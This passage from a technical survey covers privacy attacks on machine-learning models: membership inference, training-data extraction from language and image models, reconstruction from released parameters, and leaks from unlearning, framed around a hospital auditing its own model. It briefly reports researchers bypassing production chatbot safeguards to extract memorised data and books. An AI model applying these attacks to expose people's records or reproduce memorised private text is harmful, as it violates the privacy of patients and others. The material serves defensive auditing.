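Detecting a passage also did not make it easy to recover. Of the 1,000 passages that LiRA ranked as the likeliest members for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated its chance of producing the next 50. Even for the member that was easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of generating those tokens. They found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction.

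Hayes and colleagues chose LiRA because it did better than RMIA in their trials. Tao and Shokri object in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, that the RMIA implementation in these trials differed from the published method. They say the two attacks are about equally good with many reference models, and RMIA is better with few.

### Fine-tuned language models

A hospital is more likely to fine-tune a published language model, by training it further on the hospital's own notes, than to train one from scratch. Fine-tuned models are much easier to attack because the fine-tuning data is usually small, training often passes over it several times, and the attacker can use the published original as a reference model that wasn't trained on the notes. With a single reference model, Tao and Shokri reached an AUC of 0.843 on a small model fine-tuned for one pass over news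 articles, and 0.945 after four passes.

In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (April 2026) trained an attack that works on models not used to train it. They fine-tuned ten language models on three collections of text, which gave them as many labelled members and non-members as they wanted. For each token, they recorded how the fine-tuned model's predictions differed from the original model's, and trained a small classifier on these differences.

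On other models and datasets, the classifier had an average AUC of 0.908 and identified 17% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. It had trained only on transformers, the usual design for language models, but did even better on three models with different designs, with AUCs from 0.936 to 0.972. Ilić and colleagues conclude that the leak comes from the way language models train, whatever their internal design. Their evidence is for fine-tuning, and the attacker needs both the original model and the fine-tuned model's full token probabilities. A service that returns only text would block this attack, but a hospital that published the fine-tuned model's parameters would give the attacker everything required.

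A passage can have a high membership score even if its sensitive part has not leaked. Tao and Shokri tested a model fine-tuned on text with invented personal details, and found that the private tokens had slightly lower membership scores on average than the rest. Some of the most strongly memorised passages contained no private details. In long passages, ordinary words could also hide a strong signal from a single private token. A tester who knows where the names and diagnoses are should therefore check those tokens separately.

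### Tests that detect the wrong difference

Many studies of large language models have reported AUCs of around 0.8 without any reference models. Hayes and colleagues explain that these studies usually took texts written before the model's training cutoff as members and newer texts as non-members. The two groups then differ in topics, names and phrasing, so an attack can succeed by picking up on when a text was written. Separate 2024 papers by Duan, Das, Meeus and their colleagues exposed the problem. Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could beat the published attacks on such benchmarks without using the model at all. Anyone assessing a membership test can run the same check. If a classifier can separate the two groups from the text alone, an attack's success on them does not show that the model leaks information about its training data.

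Duan and colleagues also built MIMIR, a benchmark that splits members and non-members at random. Tao and Shokri used it to test eight attacks on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and found AUCs close to 0.5 for most kinds of text, the exception being computer code, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.72. The result for code may partly reflect how MIMIR was built, because it removes non-members that overlap heavily with training text, which may itself make the groups differ. Tao and Shokri left out another attack because its code in MIMIR used known non-members from the test set to compute the scores.

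Similar problems arise when someone uses membership inference as evidence. Suppose a patient suspects that a company trained a language model on her leaked medical notes, and an attack gives those notes a high score. To know how much this proves, she needs the false positive rate, meaning how often comparable notes score as high when the model has not trained on them. The company may not reveal which notes it used, and she has no copy of the model trained without hers. If she estimates the rate from newer notes, it will probably be too low, because the model predicts newer text less accurately and the attack therefore gives it lower scores.

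Misestimating the false positive rate (FPR) can change the conclusion. Suppose an attack detects 20% of members, and one in ten notes of this kind was in the training data. At an FPR of 0.1%, a flagged note is a member about 96% of the time, but if the true FPR is 5%, this falls to about 31%. A hospital testing its own model can avoid this problem by setting aside a random sample of its records before training, which provides known non-members from the same population.

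### Whether the parameters reveal more than the loss

All the attacks so far need only the model's outputs. In *White-box vs Black-box* (2019), Sablayrolles and colleagues argued that reading the parameters would not help. They assumed that training ends at parameters θ with probability proportional to exp(−total loss / T), where T sets the amount of randomness. Adding Mary's scan to the training data multiplies this probability by exp(−loss on her scan / T) and by a constant that keeps the probabilities summing to one. When an attacker takes the ratio of the probabilities with and without her scan, the factors for all other records cancel, so the ratio depends on the parameters only through the loss on her scan. The constant reflects how easy the scan is, so the attacker still needs reference models.

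Suri, Zhang and Evans replied in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024) that stochastic gradient descent does not satisfy this assumption, and that the best possible attack on models trained this way requires the parameters. They built an attack that also uses the curvature of the loss around the trained parameters.

The one-step linear model from the first section shows how a record's loss can fail to reveal that the record was in the training data. Training on the record (2, 5, 1) with label 1 gave the parameters (0.2, 0.5, 0.1). The model predicts 3 for that record and also for (5, 4, 0), which was not in the training data, so if both records have the label 1, their losses are identical. But anyone who can read the parameters can see that they are an exact multiple of the first record and not of the second.

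*ImpMIA* (2025) extends this idea to neural networks. In theory, when some networks are trained until they fit their data, their parameters end up close to a weighted sum of the gradients of their training records. The attack looks for the candidate records whose gradients best rebuild the parameters, and it needs no reference models. It outperformed black-box attacks when the attacker did not know how the developer had trained the model or exactly what population the data came from.

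In practice, white-box access has often given attackers only a small advantage. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still describes black-box attacks as nearly as effective, because the final loss is the strongest single predictor of membership. This is compatible with Suri and colleagues' result, because their result concerns the best possible attack, not those researchers have built so far. So a hospital that plans to publish its model's parameters cannot rely on black-box tests alone.

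### How serious the threat is

In March 2026, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argued that researchers had overstated the danger. They reviewed 13 attacks on classifiers and proposed that an attack is a real threat only under these conditions:

- Membership would reveal something sensitive about an identifiable person.
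- The model's accuracy is at most 10 points higher on its training data than on new data.
- The model is nearly as accurate as the best available, so that someone might actually use it.
- At least 95% of the attack's flags are right when only one candidate in ten is a member.
- The attacker can afford the attack.

No attack met all of the last four conditions. Of the 37 experiments with enough information to judge, only 7 used models that met both accuracy conditions. The flags were reliable enough in only 16 of the 61 experiments. One early attack on CIFAR-100 was right for 97% of the records it flagged when half the candidates were members, but this falls to 78% when one in ten is. Jebreel and colleagues point out that attacks often flag different records when the developer retrains the model. They conclude that defences such as differential privacy reduce accuracy too much to be justified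 by so weak a threat, particularly in medicine, where even a 1% loss can matter.

Their first condition leads to what they call the membership paradox. If the training data covers a whole population, everyone already knows who is in it. If it doesn't, the attacker may have matched the wrong person, because someone else could share the attributes the attacker knows. This argument is persuasive for a table with a few coarse columns, but less so for scans, because two people are unlikely to have identical ones. Also, if a model was trained only on infected patients, membership reveals a diagnosis even when the training data doesn't include every infected patient.

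The other main objection, which Carlini and colleagues had already made, is that an attack's average success hides the individuals it exposes. The review itself counts LiRA's flags on CIFAR-10 as reliable. LiRA identified 2.2% of members at an FPR of 0.001%. With 25,000 training images and nine times as many non-members, that is about 550 correct flags and two or three false ones. LiRA still fails the review's test because the model it attacked was 90% accurate, when the best reach 99.5%, and because the attack needs many reference models. If the 550 records belonged to patients, neither reason would reassure them, because a hospital with few scans may have to release a model well below the best published accuracy, and reference models for a small classifier take little compute to train.

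It also doesn't help them that different training runs expose different people. An attack's measured error rates already include this variation, so a flag on the released model is just as reliable. The variation does make it harder for the hospital to know in advance who will be exposed. The review's argument is stronger for large models that see a huge dataset once. Hayes and colleagues found that attacks on such models had only modest average success, even with 128 reference models.

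## Measuring how much training data a generative model will reproduce

An attacker can run a membership test only on a record they already have. A model that generates text or images may output training records to people who have never seen them. Testers usually measure this extraction by giving the model part of a training record and checking whether it produces the rest.

### The 50-token test

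Suppose the hospital has fine-tuned a language model on its discharge letters. A tester takes 100 tokens from a letter, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix) and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (the suffix). *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used 50-token suffixes, which came to about 25 words in its data. The 50-token version of the test is now standard in research and in developers' reports on new models.

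At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most testers use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The model then produces the same continuation every time, so it either reproduces a training passage or doesn't. Testers count a reproduced passage as exact extraction.

Many services choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, and users can repeat a prompt. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage that the greedy test missed. The first 36 tokens were right, but the correct 37th was only the model's second most likely token, so the greedy continuation went wrong from there. With random sampling, the model produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

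They therefore defined probabilistic extraction, which measures how likely a passage is to appear at least once in n tries. If q is the chance of producing it on one try, then:

Pr[at least once in n tries] = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of reproducing a passage on each try, the chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that the passage appears at least once is therefore about 63%. Around 300 tries would raise this to 95%.

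The tester can find q without generating any text, by running the model once to get the probability of each correct token in turn and multiplying these probabilities together. The product shrinks quickly as tokens are added. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a 90% chance will produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), an auditing toolkit, includes both the yes-or-no test and the probabilistic one. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts the calculation to models that don't write strictly from left to right.

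Approximate extraction also counts near copies, such as a suffix that differs from the original by at most five tokens. Near copies matter for privacy because a letter about a patient still exposes the patient if the model reproduces it with one wrong word in the address.

### Ruling out good guesses

A model can sometimes complete a passage correctly because the passage is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data. The researchers ran the greedy test on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the model's training data and 5,000 from articles dated after that data ended.

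| Length of suffix | Training passages reproduced | False positive rate, estimated from newer passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent extraction could be good guessing when suffixes are 10 tokens long, but almost none of it could be at 50 tokens. Only one newer passage matched, and it contained text that was in the training data.

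The choice of prompt can also produce false positives. If the tester includes a passage in the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, the model will do so whether or not it trained on the passage. Cooper and colleagues tried a published method that searches for a short prompt to elicit a given quotation. The method found a prompt that elicited a remark a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended.

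They therefore count a passage as memorised only if the model assigns it a higher probability than it assigns to comparable passages from outside the training data. As in membership tests, letters held out of training at random make a better comparison than newer text.

### Canaries and exposure

The 50-token test is poorly suited to a PIN or a diagnosis, which may be only a few tokens long. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a test for short secrets. The tester plants a canary in the training data, meaning an artificial record with a random part, such as "The random number is 281265017". After training, the tester ranks every number that could have filled the gap by the probability the model gives it, with the likeliest first. The canary's exposure is:

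exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

A nine-digit canary has a billion possible values. The exposure is about 30 if the planted value ranks first, about 20 if it ranks thousandth, and 1 if it ranks halfway down the list, which is typical without memorisation. Each additional point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. The maximum exposure depends on the number of possible values, so a four-digit PIN cannot have an exposure above 13.3, even if the model has memorised it perfectly.

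In one experiment, the planted number ranked first out of the billion possible numbers. Greedy decoding would still have missed it, because the model's most likely first digit was 0.

Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that suggests how to finish sentences and was trained on the emails of millions of users. Canaries that appeared about once in a billion sequences had negligible exposure. Even a canary planted 10,000 times had an exposure of only about 10, which puts it in the top thousandth of the possible phrases. But a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised a canary planted four times. The hospital would therefore need to plant canaries in its own letters, because results from a much larger dataset could make the risk look smaller than it is. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses the exposure formula on fine-tuned language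 models, to detect memorisation too slight to show up in generated text.

### Early extractions from text and image models

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues gave the first large demonstration on a language model in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They attacked GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, without access to its training data. GPT-2 hardly overfitted, and many people assumed that such models would not leak. The researchers generated many samples and selected 1,800 candidates, mostly ones to which GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability than a comparison model did. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Of these, 46 named people in text other than news, and 32 included contact details, half of them for private individuals.

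GPT-2 was more likely to reproduce text that was repeated, even within a single document. One web page in the training data listed many links, some of them dozens of times. The full-sized GPT-2 reproduced every tested link that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest version reproduced none.

In *Quantifying Memorization*, Carlini and colleagues measured how model size, repetition and prefix length affect memorisation in GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters trained on the same dataset. They chose a sample with many repeated passages, so the trends matter more than the absolute rates. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. The share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, although passages with only a few copies were rarely extractable. The largest model reproduced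 33% of suffixes when given a prefix of 50 tokens and 65% when given 450, so a test with short prefixes can miss a lot of memorised text.

Better guessing alone does not explain these increases. A GPT-2 model trained on different data completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. On a random sample, which is closer to typical text, the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced only 7% of suffixes, even when given a 950-token prefix.

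The matching rule affected the results more than the decoding method did. Replacing greedy decoding with a search for likelier sequences raised the measured rate of reproduction by less than 2 percentage points on average. For passages with 100 copies in the training data, the rate was 15.8% when an output had to match the true continuation and 32.6% when it could match text anywhere in the training data.

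As with membership inference, the effect of size is clearest when comparing models trained on the same data. OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model from another family, reproduced a smaller share of these passages than the smallest GPT-Neo. Its developers had removed duplicates and used a somewhat different dataset, and Carlini and colleagues could not tell which of these explained the result.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, attacked image generators that work by removing noise step by step from a random starting image. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a popular open model, and generated 500 images from each. A caption normally gives a different picture every time, so they flagged a likely copy when at least 10 of the 500 were almost the same. They recovered more than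 a hundred near-identical copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, including photographs of identifiable people. This is a small yield, given that they generated 175 million images from Stable Diffusion alone and targeted the images most likely to leak.

Exact matching makes little sense for high-resolution images, so they counted an image as extracted only if its pixels were close enough to those of a training image. A recognisable new picture of Barack Obama therefore did not count. They also recovered 1,280 images from models trained on CIFAR-10, but *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that this attack relied on a searchable copy of the training set and several models trained on different parts of it. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) extracted training images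 from more systems, including Midjourney v4, and found that removing duplicates from the training data did not always prevent extraction.

### What an attacker can get without the training data

The 50-token test prompts the model with a true prefix from its training data, which an outsider may not have. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes discoverable memorisation, which a tester can reveal with the true prefix, from extractable memorisation, which an attacker can reveal without the training data. The researchers prompted nine open models with short snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each and searched the models' public training data for matches at least 50 tokens long. Each model reproduced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences. Earlier attacks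 had seemed much weaker mainly because researchers could not efficiently check whether an output was training data.

Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT for about $200 by bypassing its safeguards. Before that, ChatGPT had appeared to have memorised almost nothing, so a low extraction rate in ordinary use may reflect how a service behaves rather than what its parameters contain.

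### Whole books

A model can also memorise a few works almost completely even when its average rate of memorisation is low. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books, starting a new 100-token passage every 10 characters. They counted a passage's suffix as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection the books came from, but nearly the whole text of some books, including *1984*.

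The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. It gives the share of each book covered by suffixes that a model had at least a 1% chance of producing:

| Model | Harry Potter | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on both books. Most of the 200 books were like *Sandman Slim* in that little of their text could be extracted, though longer prefixes extracted more. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the share that could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

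The researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of Harry Potter and let it continue from its own output. The model produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. The only other text they supplied from the book was chapter headings, which they inserted where the model stopped.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter book even though the researchers did not try to bypass their safeguards. When the researchers did bypass safeguards, they recovered anything from part of one chapter to nearly complete books.

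The number of tries a tester allows can greatly change the result. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book of his that Llama 3.1 70B could not have trained on, and found by this comparison that the model had memorised 68.5% of the earlier book. Yet only 12.3% of that book had a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 tries. The least likely of the memorised passages would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries.

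Limiting queries might therefore protect much of what a model has memorised, as long as attackers can only sample from it. But anyone who downloads the parameters can use other decoding methods. Cooper and colleagues found that these methods can often recover a near copy of a passage in one try, even when sampling would produce that passage only once in a thousand tries.

Courts disagree about whether parameters that can reproduce a work contain a copy of it. A Munich court decided in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, but the English High Court decided that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training images. US courts had not yet ruled on the question when Lemley and Cooper (2026) reviewed it in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*. They expect courts to find that a model contains a copy only if the work is easy to extract.

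### Public text and text about one person

The most heavily memorised books tend to be popular, and passages that several companies' models have memorised are often widely quoted online. Phi 4's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but it could still reproduce parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* that were famous quotations from sources such as the King James Bible. Extracting such a passage reveals little about any individual and does not prove that the model trained on the book containing it.

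The number of privacy leaks depends on whether the tester counts public text. All 604 GPT-2 extractions came from the public web, but only 16 contained private individuals' contact details. The others included news reports, software licences and error logs. In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues argue that reproducing public information can still violate someone's privacy. For example, a person might publish a phone number for users of their software, and a chatbot might give it to someone else for an unrelated reason. GPT-2 also reproduced text that its publishers had since removed from the web.

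A large model is less likely to reproduce a patient's letter word for word than a famous book, because the letter has few copies. But fine-tuning on a small set of letters can make the model memorise details that occur only once. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on student essays containing personal information and on clinical cases that each had an invented patient identifier. To test the clinical models, they removed the case description and asked for the diagnosis using only the identifier, so the models had to rely on what they had memorised.

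In membership tests run on the sensitive details alone, memorisation was greater with smaller datasets and higher learning rates, and it kept increasing long after the model had stopped improving on new data. Stopping training at that point prevented much of the memorisation, and model size then made no consistent difference. But stopping early helped least with rare details that were hard to predict from the rest of the text, as names and identifiers often are. Longer training may not always increase memorisation. In a small experiment in *The Secret Sharer*, a canary's exposure peaked when the model stopped improving and then fell.

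The hospital could miss this kind of leak if it ran only the 50-token test. A model might link a patient's identifier to the correct diagnosis but word the rest of the letter differently, and the test would record no extraction.

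## Checking what released parameters reveal on their own

A scan classifier outputs only labels and probabilities, so nobody can prompt it to repeat a patient's scan. But its parameters are calculated from the training records, so if a hospital publishes the parameters, an attacker can work backwards from them to those records.

### When the attacker knows every other record

Suppose a firm publishes the mean salary of its five employees, 52,000, and someone knows that four of them earn 190,000 in total. Together the five earn 5 × 52,000 = 260,000, so this person, called an informed attacker, can work out that the fifth earns 70,000.

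The mean is a model with a single parameter m, chosen to minimise the squared error. If the loss is half the squared error, each salary's gradient is m − salary, and the five gradients add up to zero at the minimum. The four known salaries contribute 4 × 52,000 − 190,000 = 18,000, so the fifth must contribute −18,000, which again gives a fifth salary of 70,000.

The same reasoning works for any model that training has brought exactly to a minimum of its loss:

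gradient of the missing record = −(sum of the gradients of the known records)

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) solved this equation for a family of convex models, whose loss has a single minimum. The family includes logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a patient's attributes into a probability of disease. Without regularisation, a record's gradient is (p − y) × x, where p is the predicted probability, y is the label (1 for disease, 0 for none) and x is the list of attributes. The list usually begins with a constant 1, which gives the model a baseline.

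Suppose the missing gradient is (−0.2, −14, −0.2), where the last two entries correspond to age and smoking. Dividing by the first entry gives (1, 70, 1), so the patient is a 70-year-old smoker. The first entry also equals p − y, so the patient had the disease and the model assigned it a probability of 80%. The attacker recovers the record exactly, whether or not the model overfits.

Neural networks have many possible end points, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to work backwards:

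1. The attacker adds one image to the known records and trains a reference model on the result. They repeat this thousands of times, with a different added image each time.
2. They train a reconstructor network that takes a reference model's parameters as input and outputs the added image.
3. They give the reconstructor the parameters of the released model.

The table shows the squared difference per pixel between each missing image and its reconstruction, averaged over 1,000 images. For comparison, the first row gives the error of an idealised guess, which is the most similar image the attacker already had.

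| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar image already known | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Reconstruction from parameters | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Reconstruction from outputs only | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Reconstruction from parameters, initial values unknown | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The attack recovered details that the attacker could not have copied from another image, even though the models hardly overfitted. It still worked on CIFAR-10 when the model had trained on 50,000 other images. Withholding the parameters did not prevent the attack, because the reconstructor could use the model's outputs on a few hundred images instead.

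The attack failed when the attacker did not know the model's initial parameter values. On MNIST, it still failed with five million reference models trained from varied starting values. This protects a hospital that trains from a secret random start, but Balle and colleagues point out that when a model is fine-tuned from a public one, anyone can know its starting values.

The hospital knows all of its own records, so it can play the informed attacker against its model before releasing it.

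### Solving for the training images

An attacker who knows none of the records has many more unknowns to solve for. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, showed that this can still be possible for small networks that sort images into two classes. They relied on theorems about where training ends:

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

θ is the list of parameters, xᵢ is a training image and yᵢ is its class, +1 or −1. Φ is the network's output, whose sign gives the predicted class, and ∇Φ is the gradient of that output, not of the loss. The coefficients λᵢ are never negative and are zero for every image except those closest to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

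In a linear model, ∇Φ is the record, so the parameters are a weighted sum of records. The one-step model from the first section, with parameters (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) = 0.1 × (2, 5, 1), is an example with one record. After a larger network has classified every image correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the parameters larger. The images nearest the boundary then have the highest loss, so they dominate the updates and determine the direction in which the parameters grow.

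The theorems cover networks of ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Multiplying every parameter by a constant must also multiply the network's output by a power of that constant. Strictly, the equation holds only for the direction of the parameters, and only after infinitely long training in tiny steps.

To attack a network, Haim and colleagues started with random noise images and random coefficients. They then adjusted both to bring the right-hand side of the equation as close as possible to the published parameters, with penalties for negative coefficients and impossible pixel values. They did not need to know the exact number of training images, because surplus images can have coefficients of zero.

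The experiments used networks trained on 500 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, the attack had about 4 million equations, one per network parameter, and about 1.5 million unknown pixel values. It recovered dozens of slightly noisy but recognisable training images. The networks had also learned general patterns, since they were 88.0% accurate on new MNIST digits and 77.6% accurate on new CIFAR-10 images. As the theory predicts, the good reconstructions were of images near the decision boundary. In a hospital's data, these would be the borderline cases. Larger training sets made reconstruction harder.

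Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, extended the attack to more than two classes. They obtained 101 good reconstructions with ten classes and 40 with two, using networks trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The number was probably higher with ten classes because more classes leave more images near a boundary between classes. They also recovered images from a network trained on 5,000 images, whereas earlier work had used at most 1,000.

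Their version also works with other losses if training uses weight decay (L2 regularisation). At the end of such training, weight decay's pull towards zero exactly balances the records' gradients, so the parameters are again a weighted sum of gradients. Some amounts of weight decay made reconstruction easier and allowed Buzaglo and colleagues to attack a convolutional network, a common design for images. A hospital that adds weight decay to reduce overfitting could therefore make this leak worse.

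*Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) applies the same equation to models that developers build on top of a network trained for another task. This is closer to how a hospital would build a model, but the scale is still small. *ImpMIA* uses the equation to test whether known examples were in the training data. In a later version of that paper, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) say that all these reconstructions are limited to a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple networks.

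### Whether the equation has only one solution

Haim and colleagues could not fully explain why their search ended at real training images, because nothing guaranteed that the equation had only one solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that the equation can have infinitely many solutions.

In the linear example, an attacker can replace the record (2, 5, 1), which has coefficient 0.1, with two records, (3, 5, 1) and (1, 5, 1), each with coefficient 0.05. The weighted sum is still (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), so the attacker cannot tell from the parameters whether the model trained on the one record or the two. An attacker can also merge two records into one. The same splits and merges work in a two-layer ReLU network as long as the old and new records have the same class and activate the same units.

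How far apart the two halves can move depends on whether the training images leave some direction unused, or nearly so. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are almost always black. Refael and colleagues proved that if a direction is entirely unused, some solutions lie arbitrarily far from the real data. If the images use it slightly, the theorem guarantees only a limited distance.

The researchers trained a network on 500 artificial records, all at distance 1 from the origin, and started the attack at various distances. Every run fitted the equation about equally well, but the recovered records were further from the real ones when the starting distance was wrong. The researchers also shifted all the pixel values in a CIFAR training set by a fixed amount unknown to the attacker. With a shift of 0.5, the attack recovered only vague resemblances to a few training images, and with a shift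 of 5 it failed.

Haim and colleagues relied on knowing the range of valid pixel values. Attackers usually know this for images, so the critique gives a hospital little reassurance. Refael and colleagues suggest secretly shifting the data as a defence, but accept that an attacker might infer the shift from the model. A hospital that wants others to use its model would also have to tell them how to prepare their scans, which would reveal the shift.

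The two papers also seem to disagree about long training, but both can be right. Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions from networks trained for longer. Refael and colleagues argue that such networks are harder to attack, because a closer fit to the equation allows records to split further apart, but their argument concerns attackers who do not know the data's range.

In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (May 2026), Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues proved a result in the other direction. If a network is wide enough, meaning its hidden layer has enough units, then with high probability every exact solution of a similar equation is close to the real training set. Each training record has a reconstruction that is closer to it than any other training record is. Earlier guarantees of this kind required infinitely wide networks.

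The two theorems make different assumptions:

| | Many solutions (Refael and colleagues) | Recovery (Tansley and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records | Unknown | Known |
| Scale of the records | Unknown | All have the same known length |
| Initial parameters | Not used | Known |
| Network | Two layers of parameters, ReLU units | Two layers, but only the last one trained; smooth units with bounded output |
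| Training loss | Logistic or exponential | Squared error |

These assumptions rule out the splits and merges. Splitting a record changes the number of records, and merging two different records of equal length into their average always produces a shorter one. Splitting also relies on ReLU units being linear between switching points, which smooth curved units are not.

An attacker who knows the initial parameters can even benefit from the unused directions. Each update to a network's first layer is a combination of training records, so the layer's total change during training reveals which directions the data occupy. The attacker can then search only those directions. In tests on artificial data, this let Tansley and colleagues recover records from networks about half as wide as a search of all directions needed.

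Their theorem also assumes that training and the attacker's search both reach an exact minimum, which is hard to ensure in practice. They recovered images from ordinary ReLU networks with up to five layers, but those networks were trained on at most 100 CIFAR-10 images. Neither theorem shows what an attacker could recover from a large network trained on 50,000 scans. Even a plausible-looking reconstruction from such a network would be weak evidence of a leak unless someone could check it against the training data.

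### Comparing two versions of a model

An attacker with two versions of a model may be able to infer one record without knowing any of the others. Suppose the fifth employee leaves and the firm updates its mean salary from 52,000 to 47,500. The total has fallen from 5 × 52,000 = 260,000 to 4 × 47,500 = 190,000, so anyone who saw both means can work out that the departed employee earned 70,000.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, did the equivalent for linear regression. Unlearning means updating a model to remove a record's influence, and their developer did this in the most thorough way, by retraining from scratch without the record. If β⁺ and β⁻ are the parameters before and after the deletion, then:

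C(β⁺ − β⁻) = α × x

Here x is the deleted record, α is an unknown number and C is a matrix that describes how the attributes vary together in the training data. The attacker estimates C from other people's records from the same population. Multiplying the change in parameters by this estimate gives the deleted record at the wrong scale, and dividing by the entry for the constant 1 corrects it, as in logistic regression.

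Comparing a linear model's parameters before and after a deletion recovered the deleted records almost perfectly on census data about incomes in three US states. Yet the LiRA membership attack did little better than guessing against a single linear model trained on such data, even with 64 reference models. A hospital could therefore test each version of its model separately, find no leak, and still expose a patient who asked for deletion by releasing both.

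For other models, Bertran and colleagues approximated the deleted record's gradient from the change in parameters. With logistic regression and similar models, they recovered many records and images closely but not perfectly. These models were far simpler than modern networks, and each deletion involved one record. If the hospital deletes several records at once, the change in parameters mixes their contributions.

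An attacker may not need the parameters. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) describes an attack on nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new record the label of the most similar training record. By querying the classifier before and after a deletion, the attacker could fully recover the deleted record's attributes. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) states more generally that seeing both versions of a model reveals extra membership information if unlearning changes the model's behaviour differently on members and non-members.

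*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) warns that an attacker can reconstruct text deleted from a language model by comparing the probabilities that the versions before and after deletion assign to it, and that comparing their parameters exposes even more. This puts developers in a dilemma, because clear evidence that they removed a record is also evidence that the model was trained on it.

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) objects that attackers can rarely get both versions of a model, because the updated one usually replaces the old one. This is reasonable for a query service whose users did not save earlier answers, but not for a hospital that has published its parameters, because the hospital cannot recall downloaded copies.

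Deleting some people's data can also expose people who did not ask for deletion. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers, retrained them without some of the images, and ran membership attacks on the images that remained. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, an existing attack identified 72.3% of the remaining images from the original model and 86.4% from the retrained one. Their own attack, which only needed to query the two models and compare their probabilities for the correct label, identified 94.6%.

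These percentages count only members, so part of the increase could come from attacks that label images "member" more often. But the new attack was also tested on distinguishing remaining images from deleted ones and from images that neither model had trained on. It scored 92.5% on this task, compared with about 33% for guessing among three equally likely groups. On CINIC-10, another image collection, it scored 59%.

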